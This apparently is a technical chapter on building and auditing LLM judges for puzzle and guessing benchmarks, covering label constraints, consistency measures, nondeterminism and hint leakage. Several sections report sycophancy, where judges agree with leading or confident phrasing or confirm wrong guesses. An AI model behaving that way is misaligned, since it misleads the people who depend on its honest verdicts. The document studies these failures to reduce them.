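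Natural questions rarely split a set evenly. When Cui and colleagues instructed the models to aim for even splits, the models asked questions such as whether the item's name begins with a letter from A to M. Cui and colleagues then told the models to avoid such questions, because real respondents may find them hard to answer. The designer of an evaluation must also decide whether to allow them, since a question about spelling uses no more of the budget than a question about meaning.

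Players rarely fail because the replies carry too few bits. The Entity-Deduction Arena has 500 things, and picking one out of 500 takes about 9 bits. GPT-4's games averaged 17.8 turns, of which 5.9 brought a "yes". Combined with the overall 20% of "maybe" replies, this suggests roughly 1.5 bits per reply and up to 27 bits per game, yet GPT-4 identified only 31% of the things. The players don't see the list of 500, so their search space is larger, but most of the shortfall probably comes from poor or repetitive questions. For situation puzzles, nobody can count the possible explanations, so we can't use the maximum number of bits to tell whether 20 turns are enough. The maximum is more useful for comparing answer lists. It differs between a two-label judge and a four-label judge, so their scores are not directly comparable, even on identical puzzles.

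### Making the judge keep to the list

The simplest way to enforce the list is to put it in the prompt and check each reply with a program. The program ignores spaces, capitalization and full stops, but otherwise requires an exact match. Searching for a label inside a longer reply is risky, because a search for "no" also matches "unknown", and a search for "yes" matches "yes, but only at first", which should probably be labelled "both".

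If the reply doesn't match, the program can ask again. The retry should include a reminder of the permitted answers, because at temperature 0 the same request will probably produce the same invalid reply. In Yue and colleagues' poker game, a player who makes an invalid move gets one retry and automatically folds if that also fails. A judge has no safe default like folding. If the program substitutes "irrelevant" or "no" after a failed retry, the player receives a made-up fact, so it is better to stop the episode, record the failure and run the episode again.

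*Constrained decoding* makes invalid replies impossible. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The software removes tokens that can't lead to a permitted answer, and the model chooses from the rest. A common version uses a *schema*, a formal description of the output. For example, a schema can require a record with a field that may contain only "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant".

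Restricting the judge's output to a fixed list guarantees a valid label, but the label may still be wrong. Suppose a judge would begin its reply with "It depends" 60% of the time, "No" 25% and "Yes" 15%. If the list contains only yes and no, the software removes "It depends", and the probabilities rise to 62.5% for "No" and 37.5% for "Yes". At temperature 0 the player gets "no", and the record doesn't show that "It depends" was the most likely reply. If the judge instead replied in free text, the parser would fail to match "It depends", which would show the designer that the list lacks a label for that answer.

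A one-word reply may also be less accurate, because the model can't work through the text before answering. Designers can avoid this by having the judge reason in private and sending the player only the label. Models with built-in reasoning reason before they answer by default. For other models, the schema can put a reasoning field before the answer field, because reasoning written after the answer can only justify it.

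Experiments on forced formats have had mixed results. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats generally lowered it more. Part of the drop came from the order of the fields, because on one task GPT-3.5 always put its answer before its reasons. On classification tasks, which are closer to a judge's task of choosing a label, a strict format sometimes helped.

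*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect on reasoning. Constrained decoding raised a small Llama model's accuracy by up to about 4 percentage points on three tasks, including school mathematics. The schema left room for reasoning before the answer. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) let models reason freely and constrained only the parts that needed a fixed form. This improved accuracy on symbolic reasoning problems by up to 10 points over the standard methods.

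These results are compatible because the harm seems to come mostly from constraining the reasoning, and much less from constraining the final label. None of the three studies tested a judge that answers questions about a hidden solution, and all three used old models, so the size of the effect for a current judge is uncertain.

More reasoning doesn't always improve judging either. Yu and colleagues took 65 guesses that all seven models outside the o1 series had judged correctly, and asked o1-preview for a verdict with reasons. It got only 29 right, and its wrong verdicts often came with longer outputs. They suggest that the extra reasoning may add noise. Harder guesses could also cause both the length and the errors, but the example of the absent-minded schoolchild fits their explanation, because the model's reasoning led to a conclusion that the text didn't support. A judge that reasons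 in private therefore still needs the rule against speculation, and the designer should keep the reasoning in the logs so that an annotator can see which sentence of the solution the judge relied on.

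## Giving the same answer to similar questions

A judge that uses only permitted labels can still answer the same question differently on two occasions. Giving the same answer when a question is repeated exactly is only one kind of consistency. Each kind needs its own test because a judge can have one and lack another.

### Five kinds of consistency

In a short puzzle from Zhou and colleagues' TurtleSoup-Bench, for example, an old man ferries a passenger across a river. The passenger gets across, but the old man dies in the river. In the hidden solution, the passenger is an outlaw who has killed a tyrant king. He keeps urging the old man not to reveal where he is, and the old man kills himself to prove that he will never talk.

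| Kind | Requirement | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact repetition | The same question always gets the same answer. | Send the identical request ten times. |
| Paraphrase | Questions with the same meaning get the same answer. | Ask in five wordings whether the old man killed himself. |
| Negation | A statement and its denial get opposite answers. | Ask whether it is true that he killed himself, then whether it is true that he did not. |
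| Entailment | A "yes" to one claim requires a "yes" to everything that follows from it. | Ask "Was it a dog?" and "Was it an animal?" |
| Agreement across players and runs | The answer doesn't depend on who asks, when, or after which other questions. | Take a question from one player's log and ask it in the middle of another player's episode. |

A person should check that the wordings in the paraphrase test mean the same thing. "Did the old man drown himself?", for example, isn't a true paraphrase because it adds a claim about how he died, which the solution doesn't settle. Some of the disagreement between wordings is random variation that also appears when the wording stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a study of judges that label text as safe or unsafe, measures this variation by running the identical prompt three times and uses it as a baseline. If answers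 disagree in 12% of pairs for paraphrases and 3% for identical questions, the wording accounts for about 9 percentage points.

The negation test detects a preference for one label. A judge that says "no" whenever it is unsure can pass the first two tests perfectly, but it will deny both that the old man meant to die and that he did not mean to. "No" is an ambiguous reply to "Didn't the old man kill himself?" Starting both questions with "Is it true that" avoids this ambiguity. When the question is negated, "yes" and "no" should then swap, while "unknown" and "irrelevant" should stay the same.

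Entailment works in one direction. If the judge says "yes" to "dog", it must say "yes" to "animal", and if it says "no" to "animal", it must say "no" to "dog". But a "no" to "dog" leaves "animal" open, since the answer could be a cat. The reply "unknown" can also break the rule, because a judge that knows it was a dog knows it was an animal. "Irrelevant" describes a question's importance and not its truth, so the tester should leave out pairs that contain it. (Grading judges have a similar test, transitivity: a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.)

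Checking pairs of answers doesn't catch every contradiction. In a puzzle with three suspects, the judge might confirm that one of them did it and then answer "no" when asked about each suspect. Any two of these four answers are compatible, but the four can't all be true.

Consistency across players is the hardest kind to test from logs, because different players rarely use the same words and the tester has to group equivalent questions first. In Zhang and colleagues' three printer games, the equivalent questions are easy to group, and the judge answers them inconsistently.

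### Measuring agreement

A simple measure is the share of pairs of answers that match. If a tester collects n answers to one question and n_j of them have label j, the agreement is

$$A=\frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose five paraphrases get the answers yes, yes, yes, yes and no. These answers form ten pairs. The six pairs made up of two "yes" answers match, and the four pairs that include the "no" don't. The agreement is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 12/20, or 0.6.

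Other measures give different figures for the same five answers. The most common answer makes up 80% of them, and a test that requires all five to match gives zero. Published figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same measure. Huang and colleagues' lowest figure, 91.9%, is the share of questions on which all three replies matched. If the remaining questions all split two to one, the pairwise agreement is 94.6%.

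Averaging A over many questions gives the observed agreement, P_o. Some of it is luck, especially when one label is common. *Fleiss' kappa*, which Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, use to compare human annotators and to compare language models, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\sum_j p_j^2$$

Here p_j is the overall share of label j, and P_e is the agreement that random answers in those proportions would produce. If 70% of replies are "no", 25% "yes" and 5% "irrelevant", P_e is 0.555. An observed agreement P_o of 0.90 then gives a kappa of 0.78. If a judge answers "no" to everything, P_o and P_e are both 1 and kappa is undefined, which is reasonable because perfect agreement of this kind is not useful evidence of consistency.

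Agreement measures reliability, not validity. The correct answer to the question about the old man's suicide is "yes". A judge that answers "no" to all five wordings has an agreement of 1, although every answer is wrong. If it instead answered "yes" to four of them and "no" to one, its agreement would fall to 0.6 but its accuracy would rise to 80%.

A consistently wrong judge misleads every player who asks, and repeating the question neither reveals nor corrects the error. But the error is the same for everyone, and an auditor who finds it can fix it with one change to the prompt or the solution. A judge that is usually right but inconsistent answers most players correctly and misleads a few at random, so luck affects their scores. Repeating the question helps with this judge. If each reply is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five replies is right 94%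 of the time.

Disagreement also sets a lower limit on the judge's error rate, even before anyone checks the answers against the solution. If a question has one correct answer, at least one reply in every mismatched pair is wrong, so the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. In the example, 40% of pairs disagree, so at least 20% of the answers must be wrong. Disagreement doesn't set a corresponding upper limit, because the "yes" answers could be the wrong ones.

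### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

A model can give different replies to the same request even when the temperature is 0. At that setting, the model always picks the most probable next token, so in theory the reply should never change. In practice, the probabilities shift slightly between requests.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains the cause. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

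A server usually processes many users' requests together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is. To save time, the software groups the additions differently for batches of different sizes, so an identical request can get slightly different probabilities at different times. When the batch stays the same, a language model's calculations normally do too. The unpredictable order in which processor cores finish is therefore not the main cause of the differences, although many people blame it.

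Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the team replaced the standard routines with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new routines raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. Serving software has begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

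An evaluator who runs an open-weight judge can therefore get identical replies, though more slowly. With a commercial service, the evaluator usually has no control over the batch. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that setting a *seed*, the starting number for the random draws, can make the draws repeatable but usually can't remove the effects of batching in such services. Zhou and colleagues used temperature 0 and a fixed seed, but their judge was still exposed to this variation. Some services don't offer a temperature setting. The documentation of OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

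A judge model is most likely to give inconsistent answers to borderline questions. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times alongside changing sets of other requests and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. The four main models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, but the pattern follows from the formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, so it should hold for larger models.

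If a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.999, rounding won't change its answer. But if it gives "no" 0.50 and "unknown" 0.48, moving 0.02 from "no" to "unknown" changes the answer the player gets. Grading judges show the same pattern. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge's answers at temperature 0 differed in 6.4% of pairs of repeated runs, and all of the differences came from 10 of the 50 items.

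Temperature 0 is still worth using where it is available. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced one judge's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% and another's from 13.9% to 7.9%.

Private reasoning makes exact repetition harder, because every extra token is another chance for the text to diverge. However, when Badshah and Sajjad ran their judges five times at temperature 0, the explanations varied but the verdicts stayed the same. For a judge that replies with only a label, Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the evaluator can record the label's probability on a single run and repeat only the questions where the two most likely labels have similar probabilities. This check is less reliable after private reasoning, since two lines of reasoning can lead to different labels with equal confidence.

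### "The Last Rose"

Players seldom repeat a question word for word. More often they ask about the same fact from another angle, as in the 30-turn log that Zhou and colleagues published for a puzzle called "The Last Rose". The narrator receives roses and a card with the word "Sorry", ignores them, and regrets it a few days later. By turn 9, the player has learned that the sender was the narrator's lover, that the two had quarrelled, and that news of an accident triggered the regret. The player then tries to find out how the lover died. The main questions, slightly shortened, are these:

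| Turn | Question | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Did the accident directly cause the lover's death? | no |
| 12 | Did the accident indirectly cause it? | no |
| 14 | Did an illness cause it? | yes |
| 16 | Was the accident directly related to the illness, for example by making it worse? | yes |
| 17 | Did the worsening of the illness hasten the death? | unknown |
| 18 | Did the accident happen after the lover left the narrator? | yes |

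Most people would say that an accident that hastens a death is an indirect cause of it. If so, the "no" in turn 12 already ruled out that the accident hastened the death, and the judge should have answered "no" again in turn 17 instead of "unknown".

The two replies are compatible under a stricter definition of cause. If the illness would have killed the lover anyway, the judge could deny that the accident caused the death while leaving open whether it hastened the death. The question in turn 17 also presupposes that the accident made the illness worse. The judge never confirmed this, because the question in turn 16 was only whether the two were related, with worsening given as an example. The judge may have answered "Unknown" because of that assumption.

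A careful player should conclude that the lover died of an illness and that the accident was related to the illness, but should treat the accident's role in the death as open. The player can't tell whether turn 12 or turn 17 is the mistake, and has no reason to trust the later reply more. It also can't tell whether the accident made the illness worse, or even whether the accident was a separate event.

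In its notes after turn 25, the player in the log treated the "accident" as the death itself. This explains several of the judge's replies, because a death doesn't cause itself, directly or indirectly. But the player also interpreted the lover's "leaving" as dying in the same notes, and the judge had said in turn 18 that the accident happened after the lover left. The two interpretations together would mean that the lover died after dying, so at least one of them is wrong if the judge was right in turn 18. The player never asked whether the accident and the death were the same event, and readers can't tell either, because Zhou and colleagues printed the log without the hidden solution.

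This could happen because the judge's prompt includes none of the earlier turns. In turn 17, the judge had no access to its answer from turn 12 or to turn 9, which introduced "the accident". Each time, it had to infer from the solution what that phrase referred to.

### Showing or hiding the earlier answers

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge in its prompt to be consistent, but this helps little if the judge can't see its earlier answers. It is more useful to define words that players often use, with an instruction such as "count anything that hastened an event as an indirect cause of it". A judge that applies this definition to answer "no" in turn 12 has the same grounds for answering "no" to a similar question in turn 17, even if it can't see the earlier turn.

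Another remedy is to show the judge the conversation so far, so that it can detect a conflict before replying and interpret references such as "the accident". But Zhang and colleagues found that including the full dialogue history made the judge in the Entity-Deduction Arena less accurate, apparently because the extra text confused it. They report no figures. Their judge was GPT-3.5-turbo, so the loss may be much smaller for a current model.

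Two other drawbacks would remain even with a better model. If the judge gives a wrong answer on turn 3 and then tries to stay consistent, one mistake can turn into several. And because players ask different questions, the judge's prompt differs from player to player, so it may answer the same question differently for different players. Dutta and Moharir found in *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) that later conversation can shift a judge's verdict even when the verdict is stable under plain repetition.

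Hiding the history from the judge avoids these problems, because the answer then depends only on the question and the solution. But the judge can't resolve words such as "he" and "that". In the river puzzle, the answer to "Did he recognise him?" is "yes" if "he" is the old man, but the solution doesn't determine the answer if "he" is the passenger. "Was that why he died?" makes no sense without the previous turn. Zhang and colleagues leave it to the player to keep track of references, which works well in their game because "it" nearly always means the hidden entity. The problem is more serious in situation puzzles, which often have several people and events.

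The designer can require every question to make sense on its own. If a question doesn't, the software can return a fixed message asking the player to name the people and events involved. Alternatively, a second language model can rewrite the question before the judge sees it, for example changing "Did he recognise him?" to "Did the old man recognise the passenger?" This model needs the conversation but not the solution, so it can't leak the solution. The player should see the rewritten question, because otherwise it may not notice that the judge answered a different question from the one it meant.

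For most puzzles, hiding the history from the judge and requiring self-contained questions is probably the better default, mainly because all players then face the same judge. Zhang and colleagues' result also supports this, but only weakly, since it is old and comes without numbers.

### Stored answers and contradiction checks

The software can also store each answer and reuse it when exactly the same question comes up again. This removes the variation that remains at temperature 0, including between players and between runs months apart. The software should delete the stored answers whenever the designer changes the solution, the prompt or the judge model.

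Exact repeats are rare, so a store of past answers is much more useful if it also covers paraphrases. A language model or a similarity measure must then decide which questions are equivalent, and either can be wrong. The questions in turns 10 and 12 of "The Last Rose" are worded almost identically, but one asks about a direct cause and the other about an indirect one. A system that treated them as the same would answer the second question with the reply to the first. The matching step should therefore match only questions that must have the same answer whatever the solution is, and pass all others to the judge.

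A store also makes an occasional error permanent. If a judge that is right four times in five gives the first player a wrong reply, every later player gets it too. The designer can reduce this risk before the scored runs by filling the store with questions from trial players, taking a majority vote over several wordings of each question, and having a person check the results. Any remaining mistake will at least be the same for everyone, and the designer can correct it in one place.

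No store can cover every question, so the last remedy is to check each new answer for contradictions before sending it. A separate model reads the earlier questions and answers together with the proposed reply and flags any conflict. It should read the whole log at once, because comparing answers in pairs would take 190 comparisons for 20 answers and could miss contradictions that involve three or more. When it finds a conflict, the software should ask the judge to answer all the questions involved again from the solution, without showing it the earlier replies, which it might otherwise repeat.

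Answers can pass this check and still be wrong. GPT-4o's guessing games passed a similar check even though the model changed its targets. The check can also raise a false alarm. For example, whether turns 12 and 17 conflict depends on how a cause is defined.

If the new answer is wrong, the software can replace it before the player sees it. If the mistake is in an answer the player has already received, repeating it would be consistent but false. Sending the correct answer without comment would leave the player with a contradiction it can't resolve. Announcing a correction would draw the player's attention to an important fact, and players who never received the wrong answer wouldn't get that help. For a scored run, it is safer to stop the episode, correct the stored answer and start again from the first question.

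## Keeping the judge from giving hints

A judge can answer correctly and consistently and still help the player more than the rules intend. A neutral judge gives no information beyond the permitted answer and treats all players equally. It meets both conditions if each reply is a single permitted label that depends only on the question and the hidden solution. Even a one-word label can be a hint if the judge would answer the same question differently because the player is stuck, sounds confident or has a particular name.

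A judge can meet only one of the two requirements, neutrality and a fixed response format. If it adds a helpful sentence to every reply, it may treat all players equally, but it tells them too much. It can also use only the permitted labels and still be unfair, by interpreting one player's vague questions more generously than the others'.

### How information gets out

The most obvious way a judge gives hints is by adding text after the label. In the puzzle about the drama critic, the player might ask whether the person with the gun wants to kill him. The reply "No, the threat is only a performance" gives away most of the solution. How often models add such text seems to depend on the labels. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts and told them to reply with one word. When the choice was yes or no, 99.4% of the replies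 contained nothing else, but 7.5% continued with more text, usually an explanation, when the choice was between two other labels, such as "valid" and "void". Telling the judge not to explain helps, but the added text is only certain not to reach the player if the software forwards only the label.

A player can also seek help through yes-or-no questions such as "Am I getting closer?" or "Should I ask more about the bed?" A truthful "yes" to either is a hint. Checking the replies won't catch these hints, because "yes" is a permitted label, so the designer has to restrict the questions. In the web-page task, Yue and colleagues require every question to begin with "Compared with the target, should I", which keeps it about the page. For a story, the designer can require questions to be about its events and people, and answer any other question with the same fixed message.

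"Irrelevant" leaves the judge the most discretion, because relevance is a matter of degree. In the puzzle about the three brothers, the player asks on turn 3 whether the bed was a bunk bed. The solution doesn't say, and the judge answers "no". "Irrelevant" would have been at least as defensible, and it would have steered the player away from the type of bed. A judge that sees the conversation could answer "no" while the player is doing well and "irrelevant" once it starts wasting turns. An annotator might accept each reply on its own, so the steering would show up only as a pattern across many episodes. Hiding the conversation from the judge prevents this, because the judge then can't tell whether the player is stuck.

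### Agreement with leading questions

The judge also gives a generous "yes" in the same episode. On turn 17, the player submits that the narrator killed his eldest brother and laid the body on the empty side of the bed, and the judge marks this incorrect. On turn 18, the player asks whether he did it to use the body as a physical barrier or weight. The solution involves neither, since he wants half of the body on each side so that he can sleep comfortably, but the judge answers "yes". The player then asks whether he wanted to divide the body in two, gets another "yes", and submits the correct explanation in its last round. The player already had the idea of using the body, so the generous reply may not have decided the game, but it did confirm that direction right after a rejected submission.

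Models that tend to agree with the user are called *sycophantic*. A sycophantic judge would say "yes" more often to players who present their guesses as facts. Evidence from plain questions about a given text doesn't suggest a lean toward "yes". Braun gave each model the same 3,394 English items in several forms. When GPT-4o was given two named options, it chose the second 37% of the time. When the first option was turned into a yes-or-no question, it gave the equivalent answer, "no", 63% of the time. All five models shifted toward "no" in English, but the German and Polish results had no clear pattern.

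Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, because four of the five also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed. That comparison seems to use the wrong baseline. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option. GPT-4o had chosen the first option 2,129 times, but it answered "no" to the disagreement questions only 1,476 times. The models therefore moved away from the first option in every form of the question, perhaps because being listed first had made it more attractive in the two-option form. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, similarly objects that the design can't separate a preference for a word from a tendency to agree.

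There is better evidence that models tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer, which Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) found in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. Relevant context and an "I don't know" option generally reduced the tendency, while step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it. A judge that has a written solution and can answer "unknown" has both the context and the option. It may still default to "no" on questions that the solution leaves open, and the bunk bed may be an example.

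Models answer leading questions differently from plain ones. Parikh tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only yes or no answers. The plain question "Is Luna the better choice?" got a "yes" 48% of the time, compared with 41% for "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% for "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before the plain question, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Newer models in most families resisted "right?", but they still agreed with the stated preference.

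These decisions have no correct answer, so nothing in the prompt counts against the user's choice. A judge has the solution, which answers most questions, so the effect on those is probably much smaller. The effect could be larger on borderline questions, where a player that writes "maybe he was flattered?" might get a "yes" that a plainer question wouldn't. Part of the effect of "maybe?" is legitimate, since the model can read it as asking whether something is possible.

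The designer can remove leading wording before the judge sees it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, found that models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and reduced the sycophancy by having the model turn the statement into a question before answering. If the evaluation already uses a second model to make questions self-contained, that model can also delete "right?", "maybe?" and "I'm sure that".

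*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites an earlier finding that asking "Are you sure?" can make a model reverse a correct answer. Hiding the conversation helps here too, because a judge that sees only the current question has no earlier answer to reverse.

The role a prompt assigns to a model can greatly change how often it agrees with the user. In one experiment in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the user on 93% of the items chosen to elicit sycophancy when the prompt set up a casual chat between friends. It agreed on 5% when the prompt assigned no role, and on 2% when the prompt made it an expert giving an honest assessment. This is a reason to describe the judge as a referee rather than a friendly game host.

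Telling the judge to resist the player's framing is less certain to help. In *SWAY* (2026), a prompt for counterfactual reasoning cut the effect of leading wording on yes-or-no replies to nearly zero, but with some over-correction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that agreeing with a user is one case of a model's general ability to revise its answers using new information in the prompt, so suppressing agreement may weaken that ability. A judge needs it to use the hidden solution, which is in the prompt, and rewriting the question avoids the risk of weakening it.

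### Complete guesses phrased as questions

A player can also put most or all of its answer into a question. One of the mathematics episodes that Yue and colleagues published starts with a list of n different whole numbers between −k and k, where n is odd. Each day, someone deletes two numbers x and y from the list and adds x + y and −x − y. The problem is to count the starting lists that can't consist entirely of zeros after n days. The answer is

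$$\binom{k}{n}2^n$$

These are the lists that contain neither 0 nor a pair of opposite numbers, such as 3 and −3. Identifying them is the hard part. Counting them only requires choosing n of the k possible sizes and giving each number a plus or minus sign.

The judge answers "no" to the player's first four questions. On turn 5, the player learns that a list of only positive numbers can never become all zeros. On turn 6, it asks whether a list can reach all zeros if and only if it contains 0 or a pair of opposite numbers, and the judge answers "yes". The player submits the formula on turn 7, and the judge marks it correct.

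This can count as legitimate verification. The rules allow a player to check an intermediate claim such as a lemma, and Yue and colleagues want to test whether a model can break a problem into claims worth checking. The player had to come up with the criterion and do the count itself. Checking first also didn't save it any rounds, because a question and a submission each use one round and a wrong submission has no further penalty. If the player had submitted the formula on turn 6, it would have finished a round earlier.

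The objection is that the judge did the hardest step for the player. The reference solution shows that all other lists fail by tracking a quantity that would have to rise by the maximum amount every day, then deriving a contradiction. The player didn't have to find this argument because the judge had already said "yes". An ordinary test that grades only the final answer doesn't require a proof either, but it doesn't confirm the model's conjecture before the model commits to an answer.

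A question can also reveal more than a submission, though each takes one round, because the judge can answer "both" to a half-right question but only "incorrect" to a half-right submission. The difference is extreme if the answer is a number and the player may ask, for example, whether it is greater than 500. Nineteen such questions can single out one number among 2^19 = 524,288, which leaves the twentieth round for the submission, so the player wouldn't have to do any of the mathematics.

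Whether a player gains by asking about its complete answer before submitting it depends mainly on what it would lose by submitting. If the player has only one submission, the question lets it test the answer without risking that submission. In TurtleSoup-Bench, the player asks up to 30 questions and then writes a summary, which a grading judge scores. The player can therefore ask the answering judge to confirm each part of its explanation before writing the summary.

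| Rule | What it limits | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and submissions cost the same | Free checks | A question can still bring a more informative reply |
| A complete guess counts as a submission | Asking for confirmation before submitting | Someone has to decide when a guess is complete |
| Only one claim per question | Whole explanations in one question | The player can check the parts one by one |
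| No questions about the final answer's value | Searching for a number by halving | The question on turn 6 is still allowed |

For situation puzzles, the first two rules together are probably best. A complete guess then gets only "correct" or "incorrect", whether or not it ends in a question mark. For mathematics, the designer also needs the last rule and has to decide whether confirming the central lemma is part of the test. If it is, the results should include the share of solved problems in which the judge confirmed that lemma.

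Complete guesses are also harder to judge, because a long statement can be mostly right. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' faulty programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. An answering judge should do better, because it can compare a guess with one written solution, whereas that task has many valid answers. But a wrong "yes" to a complete guess is particularly harmful, because the player then has little reason to look for another explanation.

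### Deliberate hints

Some designers let the judge help on purpose. In an early puzzle task for language-model agents, the host sometimes gave hints to players stuck in a wrong line of reasoning, to make the task easier. The host's prompt allowed a pointer for a player who was close to the truth but forbade revealing the truth directly. The host decided who needed help, so players could receive different amounts, and the score doesn't show how much each one got. The designers also found that their automatic evaluation was sometimes more lenient than human evaluation, especially toward open-weight models. They didn't trace this to the hints, but the host's discretion makes the cause hard to find.

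Zhou and colleagues use a more controlled hint in TurtleSoup-Bench. Experts wrote an average of 5.7 key clues for each puzzle. After each question, the judge gets a separate prompt to check whether the question touches on one of these clues. If it does, the software marks the answer. In the puzzle about the old man who ferries a passenger across the river, one key clue is that his death was his own choice, so a question about whether he killed himself should get a marked "yes".

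Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the mark by removing it and running their player again. The score fell from 57.14 to 46.73 out of 100, the largest drop from removing any single component. Removing the step that chooses the best of three candidate questions lowered the score to 49.80. A version with none of the special components scored 46.24, only slightly lower than the version missing just the mark.

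A mark that is either present or absent carries at most one bit. In the log of "The Last Rose", it carries less, because it is partly predictable from the answer. The judge marked 12 of the 14 "yes" replies, 2 of the 11 "no" replies and 1 of the 5 "unknown" replies. If H(p) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the mark adds

$$\tfrac{14}{30}H\!\left(\tfrac{12}{14}\right)+\tfrac{11}{30}H\!\left(\tfrac{2}{11}\right)+\tfrac{5}{30}H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)\approx 0.28+0.25+0.12=0.65\text{ bits}$$

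per reply, compared with 1.47 bits from the answers themselves.

This figure understates how useful the mark is, because the mark identifies a topic worth pursuing, while an ordinary answer settles one fact. On turn 6 of the log, the player asks whether the narrator's regret came from finding something the lover had left behind. The judge answers "unknown" and adds the mark. The player, who might otherwise have dropped the subject, spends the next three turns on what caused the regret and learns about the accident. Choosing which line to follow is a large part of what the benchmark is supposed to test, and here the judge partly makes that choice for the player.

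The drop of 10.4 points probably overstates how much the mark would help an ordinary player, because Zhou and colleagues built their player around it. The player keeps marked answers in a separate memory, uses them when it summarises the case, and reconsiders its strategy after three new ones. Removing the mark therefore disables other parts of the player too. The result also comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1, with a single run per puzzle. The player still scored 46.73 without the mark, so Zhou and colleagues' comparison of its search to a near-random walk seems too strong.

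The quality of the hint also varies between players, because each model was its own judge and a weak player therefore got its marks from a weak judge. In the puzzle about the stranded coworkers, the judge marked a question that it had wrongly answered "no", which gave the player a hint that the topic mattered along with a false fact about it. The prompt for the mark is also ambiguous because it has two criteria, whether the question touches a key clue and whether it agrees with the truth. A judge that follows the second criterion would mark only correct guesses.

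Hints can help a test distinguish between weak players who would otherwise all score zero. In the situation puzzles of Yue and colleagues, the weakest player came close to zero, solving only 2 of 46. Hints also make the task more like the parlour game, in which many hosts help a group that is stuck.

The case against hints is that the score then partly measures how well a player uses them and how well the judge gives them. A player that would have found the right topic on its own gains less from a hint than one that wouldn't, so the gap between strong and weak players may shrink. Scores with and without hints aren't comparable. Hints also don't guarantee a spread of scores. In the early agent task, many of the weaker models still scored zero even with hints.

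Partial credit for an incomplete explanation usually separates weak players better than hints do, because it reveals nothing during the episode. If the designer still wants hints, they should write them in advance and show them to every player at the same point, such as after the tenth turn. The designer can then run each player with and without hints and report both scores.

### Auditing neutrality

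An audit can begin by using a program to count the replies that are not on the permitted list, both as the judge wrote them and as the player received them. No unlisted reply should reach the player. The number in the judge's original replies shows how much the evaluation relies on the filter. The auditor should also send the judge requests for help, such as "Am I close?" and "What should I ask next?", and check that each one gets the fixed message.

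Next, the auditor compares how often each player received "yes" and "irrelevant". Suppose one player got "yes" to 120 of 400 questions (30%) and another to 80 of 400 (20%). If all replies were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 percentage points, so a 10-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. Replies within an episode are related, so the real uncertainty is larger. The first player may also have asked better questions, so the auditor needs a person to label a sample of both players' questions without knowing who asked them. If the judge answered "yes" more often than the person did for only one player, it probably gave that player too many "yes" replies.

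Replaying questions removes the difference in question quality. The auditor takes a few hundred questions from one player's log and sends them to the judge again under another player's name. The name could matter because a judge may favour its own model family, which a later section covers. If the judge normally sees the conversation, the auditor also replaces the earlier turns with the other player's. If the judge sees neither names nor earlier turns, the test only sends it the same input again.

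As in the paraphrase test, some replies will change even when the name doesn't, so the auditor should subtract the share that changes when the same questions are repeated under the original name. The direction of the changes also matters. If 14 replies switch between "yes" and "no" at random, about half should go each way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

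A player's phrasing can influence the judge even when the player's name is hidden, so the auditor should vary the phrasing too. The auditor can ask the same question plainly, with "right?", with "maybe?" and after "I'm sure I've got it". The set should include questions whose correct answer is "no" or "unknown", because a judge that agrees too easily will still be correct when the answer is "yes". If the phrasing changes only the answers to "unknown" questions, adding the missing facts to the solution may be enough. If the judge also starts to accept false claims, the designer should rewrite the questions in neutral form or choose another judge model.

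## Checking the player's final answer

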